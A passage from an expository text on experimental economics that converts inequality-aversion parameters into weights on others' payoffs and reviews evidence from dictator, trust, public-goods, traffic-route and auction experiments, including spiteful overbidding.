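Suppose a subject can pay to raise a stranger's payment by $1, and the price rises across questions from 5 cents to 10, 20, 40 and 80. A subject who pays 20 cents but refuses to pay 40 puts a weight between 0.2 and 0.4 on the stranger's payment. Other questions let the subject pay to lower the stranger's payment. A subject who pays 10 cents to take away $1, but not 20, has a weight between −0.1 and −0.2. Smaller steps between prices narrow these ranges.

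In the best-known dictator game, the dictator gets a sum of money and may give away any part of it, so giving a dollar always costs a dollar. A selfish dictator and one who puts a weight of 0.9 on the other player's money should both keep everything, and one with a weight above 1 should give everything away. But many dictators give part of the money, and the average gift is around 20% of it, according to *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2023). A fixed weight can explain partial gifts only if it is exactly 1.

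### Weights that depend on who is ahead

The weight may instead depend on who has more. A dictator with a weight above 1 when ahead and below 1 when behind will give until both have the same amount.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the most influential model of this kind in 1999. A player with payoff x, paired with someone whose payoff is y, maximises

- x − a(y − x) when behind,
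- x − b(x − y) when ahead.

Here a measures how much the player minds being behind, and b how much they mind being ahead. Collecting terms turns the first line into (1 + a)x − ay and the second into (1 − b)x + by. Dividing each by its coefficient on x gives the weights:

- weight when behind = −a/(1 + a),
- weight when ahead = b/(1 − b).

An a of 1 therefore gives a weight of −0.5, and the weight stays above −1 however large a becomes. A b of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, and the weight grows without limit as b approaches 1. Fehr and Schmidt require b to be below 1, because anyone with a higher b would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead by a dollar.

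In a model from 2002, Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin also give more weight to people who are worse off, but for a different reason. Their player cares, to a degree g, about a mixture of the lowest payoff (with share m) and the total payoff (with share 1 − m). Between two people, the player's weight on the other's payoff is g(1 − m) when behind and g/(1 − gm) when ahead. With g = 0.4 and m = 0.5, the weights are 0.2 and 0.5.

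When behind, Fehr and Schmidt's player would pay to reduce a richer person's payoff, but Charness and Rabin's never would. Charness and Rabin tested this on students. When a student would get 400 either way, 69% let the other person have 750 instead of 400. This cost them nothing, so even a selfish student might have done it. But in another task, half the students chose 375 for themselves and 750 for the other person when they could have had 400 each. They gave up 25 so the other person would get 350 more, which means that when behind, they put a weight of at least 0.07 on the other person's payoff.

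Whether people prefer a larger total or a more equal division may depend on who takes part. Fehr and Charness report that most economics and business students preferred the larger total, while students of other subjects and low-level bank employees mostly preferred equality.

Fehr and Schmidt's model also differs from the theorems in dividing a and b by the number of other players. With b = 1/3, a player puts a weight of 0.5 on a single other player who is worse off. If there are nine others, all worse off, the player splits that 0.5 among them, putting about 0.06 on each. In the theorems with a common weight, each player puts the full r on every other player, so a weight measured between two people does not automatically apply in a game with ten.

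Psychologists also use choices about money for oneself and a stranger to measure what they call social value orientation. The measure compares the total a person gives with the total they keep, and sorts people into types. "Cooperative" people, who maximise the joint gain, act as if r = 1, and "competitive" people, who maximise their lead, act as if r = −1. Because the score pools all the choices, someone who is generous when ahead and envious when behind can get the same score as someone who is mildly generous throughout. Fehr and Charness therefore leave the measure out of their comparison of preferences.

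### The average of 289 estimates

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected 289 estimates of a and b from 40 articles. The average a is 0.467 (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642), and the average b is 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396). Someone with these values has a weight of about −0.32 when behind (−0.39 to −0.23) and +0.49 when ahead (0.36 to 0.66).

| Type of task | a | b | Weight when behind | Weight when ahead |
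|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.467 | 0.331 | −0.32 | +0.49 |
| Recipient is passive | 0.239 | 0.369 | −0.19 | +0.58 |
| Both players act | 0.832 | 0.231 | −0.45 | +0.30 |

The average weight across people differs from the weight of a person with the average b. Fehr and Schmidt originally guessed, from earlier experiments, that 30% of people have b = 0, 30% have b = 0.25 and 40% have b = 0.6. The average b is 0.315, which converts to a weight of 0.46. But the three groups have weights of 0, 0.33 and 1.5, which average 0.7.

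The estimates also vary a great deal. Of the 145 estimates of a, 57 are zero or negative, which means no envy. In tasks with a passive recipient, the median a is −0.07, or a weight of +0.08 on people who are better off. The averages in the table show more envy partly because some studies found very large values of a. In 83 of the 140 pairs of estimates, b is at least as large as a, although Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

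Less precise studies tend to report a higher a and a lower b, which may mean that some results went unpublished. When Nunnari and Pozzi correct for this, the weights become about −0.25 and +0.68, so neither changes sign.

### Three types of student in Zurich

An average weight of −0.32 when behind could mean that everyone is mildly envious or that a few people are very envious. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, looked for distinct types among students in Zurich. The students made 117 choices in February 2010 and the same 117 again in May. They earned one Swiss franc for every 100 points and took home more than 50 francs per session on average.

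In one choice, the options were 1,010 points for the student and 190 for the other person, or 730 for the student and 470 for the other person. A student who picks the second option gives up 280 points to give the other person 280, which shows a weight of at least 1 on the other person's points when the student is ahead. In another choice, the options were 450 for the student and 1,020 for the other person, or 210 for the student and 720 for the other person. A student who picks the second option gives up 240 points to reduce the other person's by 300, which shows a weight of −0.8 or lower when the student is behind.

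In 39 of the choices, the other person made no decision. In the remaining 78, the students said what they would choose if the other person had first passed up a third allocation, an act that was either kind or unkind.

Bruhin and colleagues analysed the 160 students who attended both sessions and chose reasonably consistently. For a given number of types, their method estimates each type's weights and its share of the population by finding the values that make the observed choices most likely, so they did not have to decide in advance which types exist. The method allows for mistakes, which it treats as more likely when two options are almost equally attractive. Three types gave the clearest classification. With two or four, the estimates changed significantly between February and May.

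| Type | Share (Feb / May) | Weight when behind (Feb / May) | Weight when ahead (Feb / May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 41% / 36% | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.86 / 0.98 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47% / 54% | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.15 / 0.10 |
| Behindness-averse | 12% / 10% | −0.30 / −0.25 | −0.13 / −0.05 |

The last type's weights when ahead are not significantly different from zero. The paper states that these students would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone who is ahead of them, but its formula gives 30 cents, so the 78 seems to come from a sign error.

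Bruhin and colleagues found no selfish type. The moderate altruists, about half the students, would pay up to 15 cents to give a dollar to someone worse off and up to 7 cents to give it to someone better off. Several earlier studies had classed about half their subjects as selfish, but Bruhin and colleagues suspect that those designs could not distinguish selfishness from weak altruism. The earlier prisoner's dilemma could not distinguish them either, because cooperation there requires a weight of 1/2, so both kinds of player would defect.

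The strong altruists would behave differently in that game from players with a single fixed weight. Cooperating costs a player 1 and saves the other 2. If the other player cooperates, a strong altruist who defected would come out ahead, so the weight of 0.86 applies. The other's saving is then worth 1.72 to the strong altruist, which is more than the cost of 1, so the strong altruist cooperates. If the other player defects, a strong altruist who cooperated would fall behind, so the weight is only 0.19. The saving is then worth 0.38, which is less than the cost, so the strong altruist defects. The game between two strong altruists therefore has two equilibria, one in which both cooperate and one in which both defect.

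In February, kind treatment raised the strong altruists' weights from 0.86 to 1.59 when they were ahead and from 0.19 to 0.45 when they were behind. The effect was weaker in May, and the other two types did not respond significantly to kindness.

The types' shares and weights did not change significantly over the three months. Individual students changed more, but 76% were of the same type in both February and May. The behindness-averse type was the least stable, and only 9 of its 19 members in February still belonged to it in May.

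The weight students put on the other player's payoff when they are behind averages about +0.1, compared with −0.19 for passive recipients in the meta-analysis. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that the lack of envy may be because all their subjects were university students, who seem to mind inequality less than representative samples do, and because none of the choices included an equal division.

### Sharing losses

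The theorems are about costs, such as minutes spent in traffic, but in most experiments subjects allocate gains. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) combines 33 studies in which subjects divided a loss.

In a typical study, two players receive $10 each and then face a joint loss of $10, which the dictator divides between them. A dictator who puts the whole loss on the other player ends up with $10 and leaves the other with nothing, just as if they had kept all of a $10 gain. Players who care only about final payoffs should therefore choose the same final split in both games, whatever weight they give the other's payoff.

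Dictators put about 61% of the loss on the other person, which is equivalent to giving away 39% of a gain. An earlier meta-analysis of gains found an average gift of about 28%, but it covered different studies and subjects. Cochard and Flage also compared the two games within studies that ran both. Dictators were again more generous with losses, but by 0.18 of a standard deviation, a small effect.

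The timing of payment also affects how generous dictators are. To make the loss feel real, some experimenters paid their subjects weeks in advance. When they did this only for the group sharing losses, the result reversed, and dictators were less generous with losses than with gains. Cochard and Flage suspect that this happened because the loss group had to visit the laboratory twice for the same earnings and had weeks to think about how to keep the money. When experimenters paid both groups in advance, dictators were again more generous with losses.

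In some studies where the loss was waiting time or electric shocks, dictators passed on about the same share as they did with money. This gives some support for applying weights measured with money to games about delay. It is harder to say how much the weight itself rises with losses, because each unit of loss that dictators don't pass on always adds exactly one unit to their own.

### Objections and replies

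Werner Güth, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller found that a player's weight seems to depend on which other options are available, which it shouldn't if it is a stable trait. When proposers chose between a split of 10 each and one that gave them 17 and the other player 3, 71% chose the equal split. When the equal split was replaced with 9 for the proposer and 11 for the other player, only 33% chose the new option. The two-part form predicts some fall, because the new option requires a weight when ahead of at least 1.33 instead of 1. But such a large fall suggests that proposers value an exactly equal split for its own sake. They may also have been considering that the other player could reject the proposal.

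How much people give also depends on where the money came from. Subjects usually divide money that the experimenter has given them. Fehr and Charness describe experiments in which dictators kept more if they had earned the money or won their role in a quiz, and others in which dictators gave more to recipients who had helped to produce the money. Someone who keeps what they produced may therefore do so because of a view about fairness rather than a low weight on the other person. Alexander Cappelen and colleagues estimated these views in an experiment where the subjects' own investments produced the money. About 44% favoured equal shares regardless of investment, 38% favoured shares in proportion to investment, and 18% thought that people should keep whatever they had produced.

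Dictators may also give because they feel the researcher expects it, since giving is the only action the game allows. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found in 1994 that dictators kept more when the procedure hid their choices from the experimenter as well as from the recipient. Fehr and Charness reply that this procedure may have made subjects doubt that the recipient was real, which would reduce giving. They cite other experiments in which hiding choices from the experimenter made little difference. They also note that people have departed from selfish behaviour in experiments with stakes of up to $10,000, where giving up money to please a researcher would be expensive.

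These replies are fairly convincing about the wish to look good, but even subjects whose choices can't be traced may do what they think the experimenter expects. The Zurich results were stable over three months, but a wish to comply could last that long too. It is less clear why such a wish would lead a tenth of the students to pay to make others worse off.

A more serious problem for the theorems is that they concern games in which everybody acts. Nunnari and Pozzi estimate that people in such games are more hostile when behind (−0.45 instead of −0.19) and less generous when ahead (+0.30 instead of +0.58) than in money-allocation experiments. People may see each other as opponents in these games. The estimates of a may also include a wish to punish unfair treatment, especially when they come from rejected ultimatum offers. Part of the gap may come from the measurements. For example, one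 widely cited design cannot produce an a below 0, so it records people who are altruistic when behind as indifferent. The comparison is also mostly between different groups of people, since only two of the studies supplied estimates of both kinds.

Bruhin and colleagues also had their students play ten trust games in May. In each game, the other player could either settle for 600 points each or let the student decide. The student could then keep 1,200 points and leave the other with nothing, or give the other 900 at a cost that ranged from 0 to 900. Personality, cognitive ability and background explained 6% of the variation in whether students returned the trust. Adding a prediction based on each student's type raised this to 35%, while using separate weights for each of the 160 students gave 34%. In two further games, students could pay to reward or punish the other player's earlier choice,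 and adding the type-based prediction raised the share explained from 4% to 27%.

The predictions failed where the other player's intentions were obvious. Behindness-averse students were predicted never to return trust, but they often did when it cost them little. The altruists were predicted never to punish anyone, but they punished players who had, for instance, taken 900 and left them 300 when both could have had 600. Punishing cost 10 points for every 100 it took away, so it was worthwhile only for someone with a weight of −0.1 or lower, whereas the moderate altruists' estimated weight on an unkind player who was ahead of them was about +0.04. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that the weight depends on how kind or hostile an action seems, and that experimenters should measure this perception directly.

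## Cooperation and market experiments: do the weights predict play?

When people divide money with a passive stranger, their decisions depend only on the weight they give the stranger's money. If the stranger also has a choice to make, people's decisions depend on both that weight and their guess about what the stranger will do.

Suppose Eva can settle for 30 points each or trust Tom with the decision. If she trusts him, Tom can choose 60 points each, or take 80 and leave her 20. A selfish Eva trusts him if she thinks the chance of an even split is above 25%. If she puts a weight of −1/6 on Tom's points when she is behind or level, the chance has to be above 42%. If that weight is above 0.2, she trusts him whatever she expects him to do, because even if he takes the 80, she gets only 10 points less than if she had settled and he gets 50 more. An observer who sees her trust him can't tell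 whether she is generous or expects an even split.

Tom's choice is easier to interpret because he doesn't have to guess anything. The even split gives him 20 fewer points and Eva 40 more, so he chooses it if the weight he puts on her points when he is ahead is at least 0.5.

### Eighteen games in Tilburg

In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) asked subjects what they expected other people to do, so as to separate the subjects' weights from their guesses. At Tilburg University, 136 people played 18 two-person games for points worth 17 euro cents each. Six were trust games like Eva and Tom's, and six were prisoner's dilemmas in which one player chooses first and the other responds. The other six were ultimatum games, in which one player proposes either 50 points each or a split that favours the proposer. The other player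 can reject the unequal split, which leaves both with 10 points.

Each subject stated a choice for both roles and for every move the other player might make, then estimated how many of the other subjects would make each choice. Subjects earned money for their choices in one randomly drawn game and for accurate estimates in another.

In Eva and Tom's game, 56% of the subjects trusted the other player. On average, they expected 30% of the other players to choose the even split, which is enough to make trusting worthwhile for a selfish person. The actual share was 35%.

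The prisoner's dilemmas show how people respond to the price of helping. For each of the six games, the table lists the weight a second mover needs in order to cooperate and the share who cooperated.

| Weight needed to cooperate with a cooperator | Share who did | Weight needed to cooperate with a defector | Share who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29 | 15% | 0.07 | 10% |
| 0.78 | 20% | 0.14 | 6% |
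| 0.45 | 31% | 0.23 | 3% |
| 0.33 | 29% | 0.09 | 13% |
| 0.23 | 40% | 0.33 | 1% |
| 0.09 | 50% | 0.20 | 4% |

Cooperation with a cooperator becomes more common as the required weight falls, as the theory predicts. In the first four games, cooperating with a defector requires a smaller weight than cooperating with a cooperator. If each person had a single fixed weight, everyone who cooperated with a cooperator would also have cooperated with a defector, but far fewer people cooperated with defectors.

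Separate weights for being ahead and behind can explain the difference, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two strong altruists. But the weights measured in Zurich predict more kindness to defectors than the Tilburg students showed. About 40% of the Zurich students had a weight of around 0.2 when behind, which would be enough to help a defector in the games that require a weight of 0.07, 0.09 or 0.14. Between 6% and 13% of the Tilburg students helped a defector in those games. Perhaps the Tilburg students were more envious, or perhaps people put a lower weight on someone who has just defected.

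### Fixed weights, reciprocity and Kantian concern

Three theories can explain why people cooperate mainly with cooperators. If weights depend only on who is ahead, people care how much each person ends up with, not how it came about. Tom would then treat Eva the same way if a computer had made her choice.

In theories of reciprocity, people also care about why the other person acted. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006) defines a reciprocal person as someone who responds kindly to actions that seem kind and with hostility to actions that seem hostile. The weight depends on beliefs about the other person's intentions. In a related theory by David Levine, the weight depends on the other person's character, so people are kind to those they believe to be altruistic.

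The third theory is about people who ask themselves "what if everyone did this?" Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull call this a Kantian moral concern, and model it as a player who maximises

(1 − κ) × the payoff they expect + κ × the payoff they would get if the other player used the same strategy.

The parameter κ (kappa) runs from 0 to 1. Both terms are the player's own payoff, one real and one imagined, so κ isn't a weight on another person's payoff. A strategy here includes what the player would do in either role, so the Tilburg subjects had an equal chance of moving first or second. Alger and Weibull argue that natural selection favours this kind of concern.

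Many games don't separate Kantian concern from altruism. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an altruist needs an r above 1/2 to cooperate, and a Kantian player needs a κ above 1/2. Van Leeuwen and Alger show that dictator games can't separate the two either.

A trust game can distinguish Kantian concern from fixed weights and reciprocity. Suppose Eva is sure that Tom would take 90 points and leave her 10, when she could have had 30 by not trusting him. If she has fixed weights or is reciprocal, the size of the even split shouldn't affect her, because she doesn't expect to get it. It can affect her if she has some Kantian concern, would choose the even split in Tom's place, and doesn't mind being behind. She then trusts Tom if κ is at least 1/3 when the even split is 50 points each, and if κ is at least 0.2 when it is 70 each. With a κ of 0.25, raising the even split from 50 to 70 would change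 her decision.

An experimenter can detect reciprocity by keeping the options the same and varying what the other person did beforehand. Bruhin and colleagues did this in Zurich and found that kind treatment raised the strong altruists' weights, so fixed weights can't fully explain their choices.

### What the estimates show

Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated each subject's a, b and κ from their choices and stated expectations. They set aside 24 people with implausibly large estimates and sorted the other 112 into types by the same method as in Zurich. The results in terms of r are as follows.

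| | Share | Weight when behind | Weight when ahead | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 100% | −0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Two types | 62% | −0.12 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| | 38% | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Three types | 48% | −0.17 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| | 17% | −0.01 | 1.24 | 0.15 |
| | 36% | −0.16 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The types differ mainly in their weight when ahead, while κ is close to 0.1 for all of them. With two types, the smaller group defected throughout in 84% of its prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 40% for the larger group. In 83% of its trust games, the smaller group neither trusted nor chose the even split.

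A κ of 0.1 affects Eva's decision more than Tom's. If she would choose the even split in his place and is otherwise selfish, this κ lowers the chance she needs from 25% to 8%. If Tom would have trusted in her place, it lowers the weight he needs only from 0.5 to 0.42.

Adding either Kantian concern or reciprocity to the weights made the model fit the 18 games considerably better, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. Adding both improved the fit about twice as much as adding one. As a harder test, van Leeuwen and Alger estimated each person's parameters from 17 games and predicted that person's complete strategy in the remaining game.

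| Model | Strategies predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.8% |
| Self-interest | 48.8% |
| Weights when ahead and behind | 55.2% |
| Weights and Kantian concern | 55.5% |
| Weights and reciprocity | 59.1% |
| All three | 58.8% |

Weights therefore help to predict play, but self-interest alone accounts for most of the predictive accuracy. Kantian concern adds almost nothing in this test, and reciprocity adds about four percentage points. Kantian concern also has weak support at the individual level. After the penalty for complexity, the best model included κ for only 21 of the 112 subjects and a weight when ahead for 77. Another 21 subjects were best described as selfish.

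The estimates also depend on what the model assumes about risk. Proposing 50 points each in an ultimatum game is safe, so a cautious person may do it without caring about the other player. When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed that everyone is risk-averse, the model fitted better, κ rose to about 0.2, and about 40% of the subjects appeared spiteful instead of indifferent when ahead. With this assumption, Kantian concern did improve predictions substantially for models with one or two types.

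Risk aversion may also explain an odd result about reciprocity. In the risk-neutral model with two types, 42% of the subjects seem to have a weight of 0.23 when ahead, which falls to −0.10 after kind treatment. This would mean that they repay kindness with spite. But in these games a second mover can get ahead only after the other player has cooperated, so the estimate compares people's choices as first movers with their choices as second movers. If they propose even splits out of caution, their weight as first movers looks higher than it is. The result is weaker when the model allows for risk aversion.

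Using the actual frequencies of play instead of the subjects' stated expectations worsens the fit, and the group with a weight of zero when ahead then appears spiteful. An experimenter who doesn't ask people what they expect can therefore get the sign of a weight wrong.

### Why fair people look selfish in markets

From the 1950s onwards, Vernon Smith and others found that prices in experimental markets quickly settle where the theory of selfish traders predicts. As Fehr and Schmidt recount, economists took this as evidence that people are selfish. Later experiments on two-person bargaining suggested otherwise. Most proposers in ultimatum games offer 40% to 50% of the money.

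Adding competitors to the ultimatum game greatly changes how the money is split. Fehr and Charness describe experiments in which several responders compete for one proposer's offer. The proposer offers much less, responders rarely reject, and the proposer keeps most of the money. When several proposers compete for one responder, the responder gets almost everything.

The inequality-aversion formula can explain all of this without assuming that preferences change. For example, suppose a responder with the average values of a and b from the earlier meta-analysis, 0.467 and 0.331, is offered $1 while the proposer keeps $9. With no rival, accepting is worth 1 − 0.467 × 8 = −2.74 and rejecting is worth 0, so the responder rejects.

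If a rival is going to accept, the formula divides a and b by two, the number of other people. If our responder rejects, the others end up with $9 and $1, and the outcome is worth −0.467 × 10/2 = −2.34. Getting the deal is worth 1 − 0.467 × 8/2 − 0.331 × 1/2 = −1.03, which is better. Our responder can no longer make everyone equal by rejecting the offer, because the rival will take the dollar.

The responder would still prefer to reject if the rival were going to reject too. When both accept, a random draw decides who gets the deal, so the responder should accept if the chance that the rival accepts is above 61%. Expecting a selfish rival is therefore enough to make an inequality-averse person behave selfishly.

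Proposers are in a similar position. Suppose two of them each offer the responder $8 out of $10. The one whose offer fails gets nothing, an outcome worth −2.34. The successful one gets $2, which is worth 2 − 0.467 × 6/2 − 0.331 × 2/2 = 0.27. Each would therefore rather offer slightly more than the other. In general, when the best offer is s dollars, winning is better than losing by

(10 − s) × (1 + a − b/2).

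This is positive for any s below 10 if a is at least 0 and b is below 1, so offers rise until the responder gets everything. Neither proposer likes this outcome, but offering less would only let the other one win.

We can therefore learn very little about people's weights from markets of this type. The weights matter again when one person controls something that competition doesn't settle. In gift-exchange experiments, an employer offers a wage and the worker decides how much costly effort to make. Fehr and Charness report that workers respond to higher wages with more effort, although they would always earn the most by making the least effort.

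### Public goods and conditional cooperation

In public-goods experiments, many people contribute at first, but when a group plays repeatedly, contributions are often extremely low in the last round. Subjects may have been selfish all along and taken time to understand the game, or they may contribute only if others do.

Suppose each token contributed in a group of four pays half its value to every member. By Ledyard's rule, an altruist with a fixed weight contributes if that weight is at least 1/3. A Kantian player contributes if κ is at least 1/3, so this game can't distinguish the two. Neither has any reason to stop contributing when others contribute less.

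An inequality-averse person's contribution can depend on what others contribute. If the other three players contribute everything, keeping a token gains the person 0.5 but puts them ahead of all three, which lowers their utility by b. Someone with b = 0.6 therefore contributes. If one of the three contributes nothing, keeping a token puts the person ahead of only the other two, which lowers their utility by 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. That is less than the 0.5 gain, so the person stops contributing, even without any envy of the free rider.

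If 40% of people have b = 0.6, as the model originally assumed, the chance that three randomly chosen partners all have it is about 6%. If people start out more optimistic than this, contributions should fall as they learn what their partners are like. The behavior of second movers in Tilburg supports this explanation over confusion. They knew what the other player had done, and 31% cooperated if that player had cooperated, compared with 6% if that player had defected.

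People who can punish free riders may not have to stop contributing. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment in which subjects chose between a group that allowed members to punish each other and one that did not. Eventually everyone chose the group with punishment, where the threat alone produced full cooperation. The selfish members contributed because some others were willing to pay to punish them. Under these rules, a minority with strong weights can therefore change what everybody does. In the market experiments, by contrast, a single selfish rival can make the weights irrelevant.

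### Choosing roads in the laboratory

The best test of the traffic theorems would be to measure people's weights and then have the same people choose routes. Few studies have done anything like this, and the laboratory experiments below show only which routes people take.

In Hartman (2007), *A Route Choice Experiment With an Efficient Toll*, ten groups of 18 people played 20 rounds each, choosing between a highway that always took 20 minutes and a bridge that took 9 minutes plus one minute for each person on it. Each minute cost them points, and so money. If everyone is selfish, 10 or 11 people take the bridge in equilibrium, but total travel time is lowest when 5 or 6 do.

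On average, 10.88 people took the bridge, with group averages ranging from 9.90 to 11.35. The equilibrium would have been 10 people if everyone had put a weight of 0.1 on the others' time, and 7 with a weight of 0.5. The subjects could respond to the delays they caused when they had to pay for them. With a toll worth six minutes, the average number on the bridge fell to 5.65, and the average trip fell from 20.20 minutes to 18.51, close to the minimum of 18.32.

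This result shows that the group didn't behave as if everyone put the same substantial weight on others' costs, but it doesn't show that everyone was selfish. If seven of the 18 were perfect altruists and stayed on the highway, the 11 selfish drivers would take the space they left on the bridge, as the car drivers did in the example with lorries, and the count would be the same. Hartman found that people changed routes less often than they would if they chose at random each round. Some may have been regularly making way for others, or people may just have had habits.

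Experiments on Braess's paradox give similar results. Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) found in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* that paid subjects gradually settled on the selfish equilibrium routes after a new road was added, even though their earnings fell sharply. Gisches and Rapoport found the same whether subjects saw only their own payoffs or everyone's routes and payoffs.

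Romano, Mosso and Merlone (2016), in *The Role of Incomplete Information and Others' Choice in Reducing Traffic*, tried to reduce the harm from a new road in a pilot study with 260 students. Each student believed they were one of eight drivers, but a computer made the other seven choices. Without the new road, the drivers split evenly over two routes and each trip takes 40 minutes. If everyone uses the new road, each trip takes 49 minutes. The students avoided the new road more often when they couldn't compare payoffs with the other drivers, and less often when the other drivers were avoiding it.

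The formula for a fixed weight predicts that last finding, although the finding seems to contradict conditional cooperation. A driver gives up much more by cooperating when others cooperate. If everyone else takes the new road, a driver who avoids it loses 3 minutes and saves the others 21, which requires a weight of only 1/7. If everyone else avoids it, a driver who also avoids it gives up a saving of 12 minutes to spare the others 12, which requires a weight of 1.

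Repeated play with the same partner can produce cooperation that one might mistake for altruism. In *How individuals learn to take turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues had 24 pairs choose between a freeway and a side road at least 300 times. If both took the freeway, each got 0 points. If both took the side road, each lost 200. If they split up, the one on the freeway got 300 and the other lost 100.

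A player who leaves the freeway to the other loses 100 and gives the other 300, so a player who is behind needs a weight of at least 1/3 on the other's payoff to do this. Even the strong altruists in Zurich had a weight of about 0.2 when behind, which predicts that both players would stay on the freeway. Average payoffs were indeed mostly near zero in the first 50 rounds. Later, 17 of the 24 pairs learned to take turns on the freeway, which earned each player an average of 100 points per round.

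Even a selfish player can gain from taking turns if the partner returns the favour, so the players need not have come to care more about each other. Experience seems to matter more. When two pairs who had learned to take turns played a four-person version together, they cooperated quickly, while groups that included inexperienced players struggled to cooperate.

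## Spite in auctions, contests and rejected offers

On a congested road, a selfish driver and a mildly spiteful one often choose the same route, so spite is hard to detect in traffic experiments. It is easier to detect in auctions, contests and bargaining, where spiteful people may bid more than an object is worth to them, spend too much on trying to win, or turn down money, all of which selfish people would avoid.

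### Why the loser's bid matters

In a second-price auction, the highest sealed bid wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. A selfish bidder should bid exactly what the object is worth to them. Their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay, so bidding higher only adds cases where they win and pay more than the object is worth to them.

The loser's bid decides what the winner pays. Suppose Ana values a painting at 0.4 and bids 0.55. If Ben bids 0.85 and wins, he pays 0.55 instead of 0.4, so his gain falls by 0.15. If Ana puts a weight of −1/2 on Ben's gain, this is worth 0.075 to her. But if Ben bids only 0.475, Ana wins and pays 0.075 more than the painting is worth to her.

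To find the equilibrium, suppose that each of two bidders has a private value, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and puts a weight of −s on the other's gain. Each bids b(v) when their value is v. Now suppose one bidder with value v raises their bid by a tiny amount e.

- With probability 1 − v, the rival has a higher value and still wins, but pays e more. This is worth s × e × (1 − v) to the bidder.
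- With probability e/b′(v), where b′ is the slope of the bidding rule, the rise turns a narrow loss into a narrow win. The bidder loses b(v) − v by overpaying, and the rival, whose value is almost the same, escapes an equal loss. Together these cost the spiteful bidder (1 + s)(b(v) − v).

In equilibrium the gain and the cost balance:

s(1 − v) × b′(v) = (1 + s) × (b(v) − v).

A bidder with v = 1 has no reason to overbid, because no rival will outbid them and pay their price. So we can try a straight line that ends at b(1) = 1, which is b(v) = 1 − m(1 − v). The equation then reduces to sm = (1 + s)(1 − m), so m = (1 + s)/(1 + 2s), and the equilibrium bid is

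b(v) = ((1 + s)v + s)/(1 + 2s).

With s = 1/2, a bidder with a value of 0.4 bids 0.55, as Ana did. People with low values overbid the most, and they are also the most likely to lose and so to set the price for someone else.

Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, derived the equilibrium for any number of bidders and any smooth distribution of values. If F(t) is the chance that a bidder's value is below t, and k = (1 + s)/s, the bid is

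b(v) = v + [the integral of (1 − F(t))ᵏ from t = v to t = 1] / (1 − F(v))ᵏ.

The added term is positive for everyone except the bidder with the highest possible value, and it doesn't depend on the number of bidders.

In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, a loser can't affect the price. Spite still raises bids, because outbidding a rival denies them a gain. If each of n bidders puts weight −s on rivals' gains, each bids like a selfish person facing (n − 1)(1 + s) rivals instead of n − 1. Two bidders with a weight of −1 therefore bid as if they were in an auction with three selfish bidders.

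The table gives the results for two bidders with evenly spread values.

| Weight r | Second-price bid at value 0.4 | First-price bid at value 0.4 | Average second-price revenue | Average first-price revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −1/2 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Selfish bidders pay the seller the same on average in both auctions. Morgan and colleagues proved that spiteful bidders with weights down to −1 pay more in the second-price auction, whatever the distribution of values. In the second row of the table, the two bidders' combined gain in that auction falls from 0.33 to 0.17. The bidder with the higher value still wins, so spite only transfers money from the bidders to the seller.

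An open auction with rising prices gives the same average revenue as the second-price auction, but the overbidding starts when only two bidders remain. Before that, nobody can set the final price by dropping out, so it is an equilibrium for each bidder to leave when the price reaches their value.

### Is it really spite?

People often bid too much in laboratory auctions, and spite is one possible reason. Another is caution, since a cautious person in a first-price auction might bid high to make winning more likely. Morgan and colleagues showed that a standard model of such caution, in which x dollars are worth x to the power p, gives the same bids as a weight of −(1/p − 1). In a two-person experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, people bid about two-thirds of their value. This fits either p = 1/2 or a weight of −1, and the data can't distinguish between them.

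A second-price auction distinguishes spite from risk aversion as explanations for overbidding, because a selfish bidder should bid their exact value even if they are risk-averse. A spiteful bidder would overbid more at low values, whereas someone who simply enjoys winning would overbid by the same amount at every value.

Bartling and Netzer (2014), in *An Externality-Robust Auction*, tested spite more directly by removing the opportunity to hurt anyone. Their 272 subjects in Zurich bid in pairs for 24 rounds, with values from 1 to 100 points. One group played an ordinary second-price auction. A second group played a special auction in which the winner pays their own bid and everyone receives a bonus that depends only on their own bid. For example, the bonus is 12.25 points for a bid of 50 and 49.5 for a bid of 100. In both auctions, selfish people should bid their true values. In the special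 auction, a winner who bids their true value gains only the bonus, so nobody can reduce that person's payoff by outbidding them. Two further groups played the same auctions against a computer.

| Average bid minus value, in points | Against a person | Against a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Auction in which nobody can hurt a rival | −0.4 | 0.1 |

The computer repeated bids that people had made in the ordinary auction, so the groups faced the same competition. About three of the five points of overbidding disappeared when there was no person to hurt. The pleasure of beating another person could also explain this drop, but it would also have raised bids in the special auction, where people bid their values on average. But individual bids varied more in that auction, so the average overbidding of about zero includes many bids that were too high and many that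 were too low.

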